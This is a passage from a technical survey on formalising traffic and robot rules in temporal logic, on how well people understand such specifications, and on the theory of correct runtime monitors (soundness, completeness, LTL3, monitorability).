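d > (v_r − v_f)·δ + b_f·δ²/2 + (v_r − v_f + b_f·δ)²/(2(b_r − b_f))

For the lorry this gives 17.3 metres instead of 9.

Rizaldi and colleagues derived these conditions by sorting every possible run into five cases. There is no collision if the rear vehicle stops before the place where the front vehicle started, or before the place the front vehicle had reached when the reaction time ended. There must be a collision if the rear vehicle would stop beyond the front vehicle's stopping place, or has already passed the front vehicle by the end of the reaction time, because positions change continuously and the two must have met on the way. Only the remaining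 case needs the stricter condition.

They then used Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof), to prove that the resulting checker returns "safe" exactly when no collision follows, provided the vehicles move in a straight line and brake as assumed. The proof applies to exact real numbers. For computer arithmetic, Rizaldi provides a version that works on intervals. If it returns "safe", there is no collision, but it may return "no" only because the numbers were too imprecise. He ran it on one pair of cars from a US government collection of traffic recordings, with speeds of 13.7 and 11.8 metres per second and a gap of 20.4 metres. The formula requires 15.6 metres, and the checker accepted the gap.

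A calculation can be correct and still be based on a poor reading of the law. In the test run, the car overtakes a vehicle travelling at 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h). Since the overtaking car is faster, it would take longer to stop, so the required gap shrinks to 1.4 metres. Under this definition, a driver who cuts in that closely has not "obstructed" anyone. I doubt many courts would agree, even though the slower driver would not have to brake.

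### What the proofs about lanes cover

The proofs about lanes and overtaking are weaker than the one about distance. The 2017 theorem on lane membership runs in one direction: if the test accepts a point, the point lies in the lane. A test that rejected every point would satisfy this theorem too. Rizaldi later closed the gap with a theorem that the test accepts a point exactly when it lies in the lane. (As printed, it fails for points exactly on a boundary, because the thesis counts the boundary as part of the lane and the test does not. The 2017 paper leaves the boundary out, so this may be only a slip in the text.)

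Neither work proves the converse for lane changes, that the detector reports every one that occurs. Under the 2017 theorem, if the detector returns t1 and t2, then the car was in its original lane before t1, on the line from t1 until t2, and in the next lane at t2. The thesis has four such theorems, one for each moment, and adds that each reported sample is the earliest that fits. All of these theorems assume that the detector returns a result, so a detector that never returned anything would satisfy them. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff had set a stronger goal, that each checker answer "true" exactly when the recording satisfies the rule.

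Real overtaking doesn't always follow the bare pattern of samples, so proving the converse for that pattern would not help much, even though it looks easy because the detector only steps through a list. For example, a driver may touch the line, correct back into the lane and overtake a few seconds later. The samples then show the line followed by lane 0, where the pattern requires lane 1, so the detector returns nothing. Rizaldi enlarges the car's rectangle to allow for uncertain measurements, which makes such brief touches more likely.

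A crash can have the same effect. Suppose a car pulls out just in front of a faster one, which hits it a second later, and the recording ends there. The car never returned to its lane, so there is no t3 or t4. The 2017 version then discards t1 and t2 and looks for a new overtaking one lane further left. *Begin-overtaking* and *finish-overtaking* are therefore false throughout, and Φ1 and Φ3 hold vacuously because their "if" parts are never true. *Merging* is false too, and *safe-to-return* has no vehicle to refer to, since the program identifies the passed vehicle by its position at t1. If *safe-to-return* counts as false, Φ2 also holds.

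So the monitor would report no violation by the driver in the kind of collision that the first requirement is meant to prevent. This matters because Rizaldi and colleagues want to analyse black-box recordings, partly to determine who is legally accountable. They could avoid the problem by setting *begin-overtaking* as soon as the detector finds t1, but Φ1 would then also apply to drivers who change lanes without overtaking anyone.

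### A test of "as soon as possible"

The only test of the three formulas in either work is the simulated run already described, which came from an existing motion planner. The run satisfies Φ1 and Φ3 but violates Φ2. Rizaldi and colleagues trace the violation of Φ2 to one direction of its double arrow, "if it is safe to return, the car is merging".

The slower vehicle starts 19 metres ahead of the overtaking car. If the overtaking car keeps its speed, as the thesis describes, it gains 5.6 metres every second and reaches its 1.4-metre gap after about 4.5 seconds. It doesn't touch the line on its way back until 7.3 seconds, when it is 17 metres ahead.

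An earlier return would still have violated Φ2. *Merging* is true only at t3, while *safe-to-return* stays true as the car pulls further ahead, so the two sides of Φ2 differ at the next sample. Φ3 requires a safe distance from t3 until t4, so as the definitions stand, no car whose return takes longer than one sample can satisfy both Φ2 and Φ3.

The group's remedy is to keep only the other half of the arrow, G(*merging* → *safe-to-return*), which the run satisfies. This formula forbids returning too early, but it no longer contains "as soon as possible": a car that stays in the left lane for an hour satisfies it. Both works mention that a logic with time bounds could relax the requirement instead. With a proposition *passing*, true from t2 until t3, one could write:

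G(*passing* ∧ *safe-to-return* → F[0,k] *merging*)

Someone would then have to choose k, because the StVO gives no number. The car in the test run returned about 2.8 seconds after it could have, so it would pass with a limit of three seconds and fail with a limit of two.

The software that reported the violation must use a different definition of "eventually" from the one Rizaldi prints. He prints "eventually φ" as "false until φ" instead of "true until φ". With his version of "until", this means "φ now", so "always φ" would apply only to the first sample. At the first sample of the test run, the car is neither merging nor safe to return, so Φ2 would have held and the software would not have reported a violation.

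### Other rules, other readings

Three years after the overtaking paper, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised a larger set of German motorway rules in MTL (*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*). They added a step in which they restate each rule in more exact ordinary language before writing a formula, so that lawyers can check the interpretation without reading logic.

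Their safe-distance rule uses the first of the two formulas above. They assume that the vehicle in front can always brake a little harder, which rules out the case of the lorry. They set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds instead of one second, and the braking at 10 metres per second squared for the rear car and 10.5 for the front one. For two cars at 16.7 metres per second, the required gap is 5.7 metres, compared with 16.7 metres under the overtaking paper's version of the rule, so a car following at 10 metres would comply only with the first version.

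For sudden lane changes, Φ1 places a duty on the car that pulls out, while the later rule gives the car behind three seconds to restore the distance after someone cuts in. The two rules are compatible, but a monitor that contains only the later one will not flag a violation by the driver who cut in.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways.

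| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake without reason | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All evaluated rules together | 36.56% |

If anything, the low figure for safe distance overstates how often drivers complied. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits an automated car, but people were driving these cars, and a longer reaction time would increase the required gap. Compliance with the emergency lane rule was 100% only because the recordings contained no situation in which drivers had to form one.

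The definition of unnecessary braking also contains an error. Under the printed definition, a car brakes unnecessarily when the statement "if it is slowing down, then one of two further conditions is true" holds. This statement is automatically true for every car that holds its speed or accelerates, so those cars would count as braking unnecessarily. Nearly 95% of the vehicles passed, so the program evidently computes something different from the printed definition. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would remove this error.

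Researchers also disagree about which legal source to use. Rizaldi and Althoff worked from the Vienna Convention because so many countries have ratified it. Maierhofer and colleagues find it less concrete than national law, and combine it with the StVO and court decisions. Engineers had to interpret much of the convention's wording themselves. For example, it requires road users to avoid damage to infrastructure, and the 2015 formalisation counts any overlap between the car and the edge of the road as damage.

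Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* that ensuring digital rules keep the original intent is an unresolved problem. They translate traffic rules into MTL and check the result with model checking and equivalence verification, which tests whether two formal descriptions have the same meaning. These checks can expose contradictions and translation errors, but they cannot compare a formula with what the legislator intended, because nobody has written that down in a formal language.

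### Restricting the English

Engineers who write their own requirements can avoid some of these problems by using less English. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements in a restricted language called FRETish and generates temporal-logic formulas from them. A FRETish sentence has up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The warehouse rule might read:

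When near the robot shall within 5 ticks satisfy stopped.

The requirement has no scope, so it applies to the whole run. "When near" is the condition, "the robot" is the component, "within 5 ticks" is the timing, and "satisfy stopped" is the response.

The sentence is weaker than the warehouse rule it resembles. In FRETish, a "when" condition applies only at the moment it becomes true, so the generated formula amounts to G(*near* begins → F[0,5] *stopped*). The warehouse rule applies at every sample at which a person is near. A robot that stops when someone arrives, waits a second and then drives off while the person is still there satisfies the FRETish sentence but breaks the warehouse rule.

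*A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) gives FRETish its own formal semantics and uses the proof assistant PVS to prove that the formulas FRET generates are equivalent to the sentences under that semantics. The proof rules out a mistranslation by the tool, but an engineer who takes "when" to mean "as long as" will still get a formula that matches the FRETish sentence and not what they intended.

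## Do people understand the formal specifications they approve?

If an engineer misreads "when" in a FRETish sentence, someone may still catch the mistake before the robot runs, because people usually read a specification before approving it. Engineers call this validation, which means checking that a specification matches what people need, rather than that a system meets the specification. Validation works only if the reader understands the formula.

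Robotics researchers often claim that people can read temporal logic. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this by searching a publication database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that formal specifications are interpretable. Three cited social-science research in support, and in none of the 25 did anyone other than the paper's own authors interpret the formulas.

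### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory then ran their own test with 62 adults. They recruited members of the general public from a volunteer pool and wrote to formal-methods research groups to find experts. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods.

Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a map for a game of capture the flag on a grid, with an STL specification that restricted how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to avoid the red players (who never moved), reach the flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, and they had three possible answers:

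- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because blue could satisfy it and still lose.

Some cases showed the specification as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

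Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications, but usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. The gap between right and wrong answers was large in both cases (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In a safety review, wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous error, because the reviewer's job is to catch specifications that permit an accident.

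The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. The text version spelled out every symbol, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but none was very long (17 to 49 symbols). Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28).

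Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence was almost useless for judging whether they were right. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

### Judging every plan

Validating a rule is harder than comparing a formula with a recording. A reader can see that run B breaks the warehouse rule by checking eleven samples, but to validate the rule, the reader has to consider every run that satisfies it and ask whether any is unacceptable.

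Run A and many similar runs satisfy the warehouse rule and look fine. To find the rule's weakness, somebody has to think of a run in which the robot creeps forward between brief stops. One such bad run is enough to reject a specification, however many good runs it allows. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found a single winning plan, which would explain why they missed the specifications that allowed a loss.

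An operator who approves a robot's rules has to do the same kind of search, so the experiment is more relevant to approval than a test on single traces would be. But it doesn't show how often working engineers get this wrong. The game was new to everyone, most participants had no training, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. Siu and colleagues decline to apply the figures to real robots.

### Making people draw examples

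If readers stop at the first good plan, making them work through more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024) with 55 people and a similar game. Blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols as valid or invalid, so guessing would average 50% correct.

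A control group only read the specifications. The other two groups had to draw plans before they answered. To answer "valid", they drew three plans that satisfied the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", they drew one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these groups, a runtime monitor checked each plan and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
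|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing plans, with a monitor checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored better than guessing, but their scores did not differ significantly. Each group had only 16 to 18 members, and the analysis left out eight people who gave up, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The scores are higher than in 2023, but participants chose between two answers instead of three, so the increase isn't evidence of better understanding.

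The drawings show two separate difficulties. In the group without a monitor, 34% of the plans didn't satisfy the specification they were supposed to illustrate, so those participants had misread the formula or ignored part of it. Participants who read the formula correctly could still misjudge whether it was valid. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers came with correctly drawn plans more often than right answers did. A participant could draw three correct winning plans and answer "valid" without finding the losing one.

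One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

They found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the affirmation bias did not reappear. (The paper's appendix also swaps the two sides of "until" in its definition of STL. This can't have affected the results, because the experiment didn't use "until".)

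### What people misread in LTL

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the narrower skill of understanding a single formula. They began the work after two of them heard a robot planning talk that introduced LTL with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Their study had four rounds, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. In the last three rounds, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. The students got 23% to 24% of the translations into English wrong, and 47% of the translations into LTL. The researchers got 15% of the translations into English wrong, and 28% of the translations into LTL.

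The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Without its G, the warehouse rule becomes near → F[0,5] stopped, which applies only to the first sample. Nobody is near at step 0 of run B, so run B would pass.

Many participants misread "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that its right side never has to come true. On that reading, a robot that waits forever at an aisle that never clears satisfies *stopped* U *clear*. Others thought that the left side has to become false when the right side becomes true, so the robot must drive off as soon as the aisle is clear. *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of teaching slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), shows this misreading next to the correct reading.

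Participants often wrote G(red) U (not red) when they meant that a light is red and then goes off. Greenman and colleagues describe this formula as unsatisfiable, meaning that no trace satisfies it. That is not quite right under the usual definition of "until", because the formula is true exactly when the light is off at the first step. If the light is off at that step, the right side is true immediately and the left side doesn't have to hold at any step. If the light is red at that step, the formula requires it both to stay red forever and to go off at some point, which is impossible.

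A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, collected more than 3,000 answers, some about LTL and others about LTLf, the version of LTL for traces that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different sets of questions, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Group | Judging one trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
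|---|---|---|---|
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

In every group, judging a trace was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. The symposium researchers were short of time, which may have made their answers less accurate. One task was to write "Red is on exactly once" as a formula. Fourteen people, some of them at the symposium, wrote F(red ∧ X(G(¬red))), where X means "at the next step". This formula only requires that the light be red at some point and never red again, so a light that flashes red twenty times and then stays off also satisfies it.

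Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 answers about single traces and found signs of an affirmation bias there too. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in all three rounds for traces that satisfied the formula, but in only two for traces that violated it.

### Formal sentences in English

Restricted English languages, such as FRETish and HanforPL, remove the symbols but keep the formal semantics. HanforPL is a language of sentence patterns from the University of Freiburg. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested how well 37 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, understood HanforPL, and analysed 36 of the answer sets. For each of 17 patterns, participants judged whether each of four timing diagrams satisfied the sentence. A program computed the correct answers from the formal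 semantics.

The 26 people with no training in HanforPL got 75% right and the ten with some training got 79%, not a significant difference. Experience with formal logic correlated strongly with the score (0.65), while experience in requirements engineering showed only a weak trend that could be due to chance. Henkel and colleagues consider the results favourable because they deliberately chose many difficult cases and people did well on most of the patterns that industry uses often.

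Some of those difficult cases matter for the warehouse. In HanforPL, the rule would read roughly "if a person is near, then the robot is stopped after at most 0.5 seconds". Only 47% of participants correctly said that a sentence of this form was satisfied when the "then" part was already true when the "if" part became true. The rest would presumably have reported a violation if the robot was already standing still when the person arrived.

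Participants did worst on the phrase "once R becomes satisfied". Formally, it requires R to change from false to true during the recording. They also applied it when R was true from the start, and only 11% to 17% of their answers to those questions were correct. Guessing would have given 50%, so most participants evidently misread the phrase in the same way. Training in logic hardly helped. If someone switches on a robot while a person is already standing beside it, a rule that begins "once a person becomes near" does not apply, but most readers would think it does.

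People also misread "If R holds, then S holds as well". When S was true and R was false, 36% thought the sentence was violated. In the warehouse example, they would object to a robot that stops when nobody is near. Such readers are also unlikely to expect the rule to hold all night in an empty warehouse.

The language itself causes some of the misunderstanding. "R holds after at most two seconds" formally means that R must then stay true, but with an "if" clause in front, the same words require R to hold only briefly. The designers introduced this inconsistency by accident when they extended the language.

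### Letting a program question the specification

Formal semantics is still useful even though people misread formulas, since they misread ordinary English too. A program can compute exactly which runs a formula allows, which it can't do for an English sentence, and then show the reader consequences they had not thought of.

The simplest check is satisfiability, which tests whether any trace satisfies the specification. Two people in the later study by Greenman and colleagues tried to describe a blue light that switches on and off at alternate steps, and wrote G(blue ∧ X(¬blue)). This requires the light to be on at every step and also off at the next. No trace can do that, so a satisfiability check would reject the formula. The check would accept G(red) U (not red), because a trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it.

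A vacuity check looks for rules that can be satisfied only when they never apply. Suppose someone adds a second rule, G(¬stopped), to the warehouse specification to keep traffic moving in the aisles. Both rules can be satisfied together, but only in runs where nobody ever comes near. A program detects this by adding the condition F near ("a person is near at some point") and finding that the three formulas cannot all be satisfied.

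Participants in the same study missed a problem of this kind in G(red → X(¬red ∧ X(red))). The formula requires every red light to be followed by another two steps later, so no finite trace satisfying it can contain a red light. Seven answers described the formula as an ordinary blinking pattern, for example one that needs at least three steps.

The creeping robot passes both checks because people do come near in many of the runs that satisfy the original rule. A program can expose the problem by comparing that rule with an alternative, such as G(near → F[0,5] G[0,10] stopped), which requires the robot to stop within half a second and then stand still for a full second. The program searches for a run that satisfies the original rule but violates the alternative. The creeping run is one, and the engineers only have to decide whether they would accept it.

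*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that repeats this step until it finds the right formula. In its example, a user wants a robot to deliver whatever it picks up. The program's current candidate formula requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. The program shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which satisfies the formula, and the user rejects the run. This method avoids most of the errors described above because the user doesn't have to read a formula, but the user must still recognise unwanted behaviour in a run.

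It is harder to decide which runs a program should show when there is no rival formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest runs with low robustness scores, since these only just satisfy the specification. That would not single out the creeping robot, which can score 0.05, the same as run A, if it comes to a complete rest at each stop.

### Assumptions and assertions in Lola

Engineers can also state their expectations of a monitor separately and have a program check that the monitor meets them. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, adds this feature to Lola, a language for monitors that compute output streams from streams of sensor data. (RTLola, which rejects monitors with unbounded memory, is Lola's real-time extension.) An "assume" line states a condition on the inputs, and an "assert" line states what must be true of the outputs when that condition holds.

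The main example is a drone with three emergency responses: braking during take-off, opening a parachute, and climbing for another landing attempt. The assertion is that the monitor never triggers two of them at once. Braking applies only below 1 metre, the parachute only above 100 metres, and climbing only from 10 metres up during a landing, so the altitude limits alone would allow the parachute and the climb to coincide above 100 metres. The parachute also requires the drone to have left its permitted area, so the assertion holds if the drone never lands outside that area, as the engineers assume.

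An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together, does the proof by induction. It first checks the assertion at the start of the stream, where defaults replace the missing earlier values. It then checks a step in the middle, assuming the assertion held at the neighbouring steps, and finally the end, where future values are missing. If a check fails, the engineer gets a counterexample. The method is sound, so an assertion that passes holds under the assumptions. It is not complete, because the solver may start the middle step from values that no real run reaches and so reject a correct specification.

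Dauer and colleagues applied the method to ten specifications drawn from interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The people who wrote the specifications had tested them on log files and in simulations and considered them correct. The solver exposed problems in five.

- **Fuel:** The monitor computed the share of fuel used instead of the share remaining. With a full tank it would have reported "danger", and with an almost empty one it would have seen nothing wrong. The engineers had asserted that a fuel warning, once true, stays true, and the solver found a run in which it did not.
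- **Frozen sensor:** The monitor raised an alarm when a sensor kept repeating the same value. Missing values at the start counted as zero, so a first reading of exactly zero looked like a sensor that had been stuck for some time.
- **Choice of sensor:** The monitor trusted whichever of two sensors had a score of at least 50%. The scores always added up to 100%, so in a tie it trusted both.

An engineer could assert that the warehouse monitor reports a violation whenever a person is near at one sample and the robot moves at that sample and the next five. If the counter ran to six instead of five, the solver would return a run like run B.

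People still have to write the assertions, and they can misread those as well. The method helps because the same mistake has to appear in both the monitor and the assertion to go unnoticed. Dauer and colleagues suggest having different people write the two, although that won't help if both misunderstand "until" in the same way. The assumptions also come from people. Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, in the longer journal version of the paper, state that the proof takes them as valid, and add a monitor that checks them during the flight. (Whether the generated code follows the Lola specification needs a separate proof.)

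### Which aids have been tried on people

Siu and colleagues tested English text and decision trees, and Hurley and colleagues tested drawing plans with and without a monitor's feedback. None of these significantly improved accuracy. Both teams recommend showing readers well-chosen example runs, but neither has tested runs that a program selects.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a different task, asking questions about an agent's behaviour. People without training in logic used an interface, ASQ-IT, that expressed their questions in LTLf. Most could find suitable queries and understand the output, though some struggled with the more complicated options. However, they were exploring what an agent does and did not have to decide whether a specification rules out every bad run.

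There is less evidence that other aids work. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) proposes short explanations and timeline pictures so that non-experts can check formulas written by a language model. Greenman and colleagues considered giving their students a tool that draws LTL formulas, but left it out because nobody had validated it and it might have caused new misunderstandings that distorted the results. None of the reader studies gave participants a satisfiability or vacuity check, and Greenman and colleagues asked their 57 students to check only the syntax of their formulas. Engineers with better tools might therefore make fewer mistakes.

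The evidence for the Lola annotations is the list of errors in real specifications that earlier testing had missed. The people who found those errors had also designed the method, and Dauer and colleagues did not test whether other engineers would think of the right assertions.

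## What does it mean for a monitor to be correct?

Dauer and colleagues compared each monitor with assertions that engineers had written for it. A temporal-logic specification needs no such assertions, because its formal semantics already determines which traces satisfy it. A monitor is correct if its verdicts agree with that semantics. However, the semantics applies to whole traces, and a running monitor has observed only the beginning of one, so the definition of correctness has to cover every way the trace could continue.

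Write u for the finite trace that the monitor has read so far, σ for an infinite continuation, and uσ for the two joined together. (Theorists let σ be infinite because nobody knows in advance when a run will end.) M(u) is the monitor's verdict after reading u. A monitor for the formula φ is sound if, for every u:

- M(u) = satisfied ⇒ uσ ⊨ φ for every σ
- M(u) = violated ⇒ uσ ⊭ φ for every σ

It is complete if the arrows also hold in the other direction:

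- uσ ⊨ φ for every σ ⇒ M(u) = satisfied
- uσ ⊭ φ for every σ ⇒ M(u) = violated

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A monitor that always reports "undecided" is sound because it never gives a definite verdict, but it misses the violation in run B, where the robot keeps moving past its deadline. A second monitor could report a violation as soon as a person is near and the robot is moving, and never change that verdict. It is complete for the warehouse rule, G(near → F[0,5] stopped), because every violation begins with such a sample. But it is unsound because it reports a violation at step 3 of run A, even though the robot then stops in time.

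If the warehouse monitor's counter limit is set to six instead of five, it misses run B, so it is sound but incomplete. With a limit of four, it is unsound, because it reports a violation for a robot that would have stopped at the fifth step.

### Lasting verdicts and early ones

Definite verdicts are normally required to be final (irrevocable), and any sound and complete monitor meets this requirement. If every continuation of u violates the formula, so does every continuation of any longer trace that starts with u, so completeness requires the monitor to keep reporting the violation. In run B, the robot finally stops at step 9 and the monitor clears its counter, so the monitor needs one more bit of memory to record that the rule has already failed.

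A complete monitor also gives its verdicts as early as possible, because it must report a violation at the first sample after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. In run B, this is step 8. A monitor that reported every violation a second late would still be sound, but not complete in this sense.

Some papers use "complete" for the weaker requirement. *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, by Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues, describes detection completeness as flagging all violations, or all satisfactions, but not necessarily at the earliest possible moment. A robot that has to brake before it reaches someone needs a monitor that also flags violations as early as possible.

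The earliest moment also depends on which continuations count as possible. The definition above allows any continuation, including one in which the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second at step 7 of run B and has stopped by step 8. Suppose the robot can brake no harder than it does in run A, where it slows by about 0.38 metres per second per sample. Then it will still be moving at about 0.12 metres per second at step 8, so a monitor with this limit in its model could report the violation at step 7. In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) discuss predictive monitors of this kind, whose soundness depends on their model of the system. If the robot can brake harder than the model allows, the report at step 7 may be a false alarm.

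### What a finite trace can settle

Logicians call u a bad prefix of a formula if every continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. The terms come from work by Kupferman and Vardi on model checking. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, built a three-valued semantics on them, called LTL3. Its formulas are those of LTL, but it assigns each one a value on a finite trace:

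- **satisfied**, if u is a good prefix
- **violated**, if u is a bad prefix
- **undecided**, otherwise

A monitor is sound and complete exactly when it computes the LTL3 value of every finite trace.

The available values depend on the rule. The first of three rules for the warehouse robot sets a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second.

| Rule | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
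|---|---|---|
| G(v ≤ 1.5) | Yes, at the first sample above the limit | No |
| G(near → F[0,5] stopped) | Yes, five steps after a "near" sample, if the robot has not stopped | No |
| G(near → F stopped) | No | No |

The robot might exceed the speed limit at the next sample no matter how long it has obeyed it, so the first rule has no good prefix. The second rule has none for the same reason.

The third rule has neither good nor bad prefixes, because any finite trace can be extended to satisfy the rule or to violate it. If the robot stands still forever after the trace ends, every "near" sample has a stop after it, so the rule holds. If the person instead stays near forever and the robot never stops, the rule fails. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give this argument for requests and acknowledgements and conclude that no runtime monitor is useful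 for such a property.

So for the third rule, a monitor that always reports "undecided" is sound and complete, and therefore correct, but its reports give no information about whether the robot obeys the rule. The engineers can avoid this by adding a deadline, even a generous one. If the robot has an hour to stop, the rule uses F[0,36000], and a finite trace can refute it.

### Building a monitor from a formula

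The LTL3 values of a formula's parts don't always determine the value of the whole formula. For example, the warehouse rule and G(¬stopped) can both hold only if nobody ever comes near. When a person comes near at step 3, each rule on its own is still undecided, but together they are already violated, whereas two undecided rules usually remain undecided when combined.

Bauer and colleagues therefore work with the whole formula. They start from a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if some path through the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often. Their construction has four steps:

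1. Build one automaton that accepts the traces satisfying φ and another that accepts those violating it.
2. In each automaton, mark every state from which the machine could still accept some infinite continuation.
3. Convert both into deterministic machines for finite traces, so that each trace leads to exactly one state.
4. Run the two side by side, and merge states that behave identically.

The verdict is "violated" if the trace so far no longer leads to a marked state in the automaton for φ, because no continuation can then satisfy φ. The verdict is "satisfied" if the trace no longer leads to a marked state in the automaton for violations. Otherwise both outcomes remain possible. Bauer and colleagues prove that the final machine's output equals the LTL3 value on every finite trace.

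For *stopped* U *clear*, the final machine has three states. It starts in "undecided" and stays there while the robot stands still and the aisle is not clear. It moves permanently to "satisfied" if the aisle clears, or to "violated" if the robot moves first. A robot that waits forever at a blocked aisle also violates the formula, but the machine never reports this because the aisle might still clear at the next sample.

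In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. For the LTL formulas in a well-known collection of specification patterns, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. The implementation avoids the second exponential by tracking a set of possible states during the run instead of building the deterministic machine beforehand.

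Amjad and colleagues gave LTL3 a semantics built up from the parts of a formula, which Bauer and colleagues had thought impossible. They assign each formula one set of traces that settle it as true and another set that settle it as false. Both sets can include finite and infinite traces. When two formulas are joined by "or", a finite trace settles the result as true if each of its infinite continuations makes at least one of the two formulas true. This catches cases like the conflict at step 3. They also show that the infinite traces in each set uniquely determine the finite ones. LTL3 is therefore another presentation of ordinary LTL, and adopting it does not change what a formula requires of a complete run. All of their proofs have been checked in Isabelle.

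### Four definitions of "monitorable"

A rule is monitorable if finite observation can settle whether it holds, but researchers disagree about how often this has to be possible. The definitions in the table become stricter from top to bottom, and each example fails the definition below it.

| Definition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one finite trace settles the rule | The rover's radiation rule, described below |
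| Bauer and colleagues | Every finite trace has some extension that settles the rule | Never exceed the speed limit, and eventually reach the dock |
| Amara and colleagues | A sound monitor catches every violation, or a sound monitor catches every satisfaction | The warehouse rule |
| Strong | Finite observation settles every run, whichever way it goes | The warehouse rule for a single shift |

The radiation rule comes from Ferrando and Cardoso, who based it on an existing simulation of a rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. Radiation stays low until the rover meets either a high or a medium level. After a high reading, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone, and the monitor reports "satisfied" when it sets off. After a medium reading, the rover must inspect the tanks again and again, forever. The monitor can then never reach a verdict, because any finite record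 of inspections leaves open whether they will continue. Bauer and colleagues call a trace after which no verdict is possible an ugly prefix, and their definition excludes any rule that has one.

Ferrando and Cardoso argue that excluding the whole rule wastes the useful part. Their program searches the finished monitor for undecided states from which no path leads to a definite verdict. It relabels these as "give up", so the rover can switch the monitor off and free its memory. For the simpler rule that the rover must always eventually inspect tank 1, the monitor starts in a "give up" state.

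A fourth verdict for giving up does not cover every case in which the monitor never decides. If the rover never leaves high radiation, the monitor stays at "undecided" for as long as it runs, because the rover could still leave. A deadline for leaving would help more here.

The next two definitions classify the speed-and-dock rule differently. Any finite trace that has not already violated the rule can be extended with a burst of speed that does, so the rule meets the definition of Bauer and colleagues. Amara and colleagues would count it as unmonitorable, because finite traces can neither reveal every violation nor confirm that the rule holds. A robot that drives slowly forever and never reaches the dock violates the rule, but no finite trace shows this, and a robot that reaches the dock might still speed later. In practice, the engineers can use two monitors, one that catches every breach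 of the speed limit and one that reports when the robot has reached the dock.

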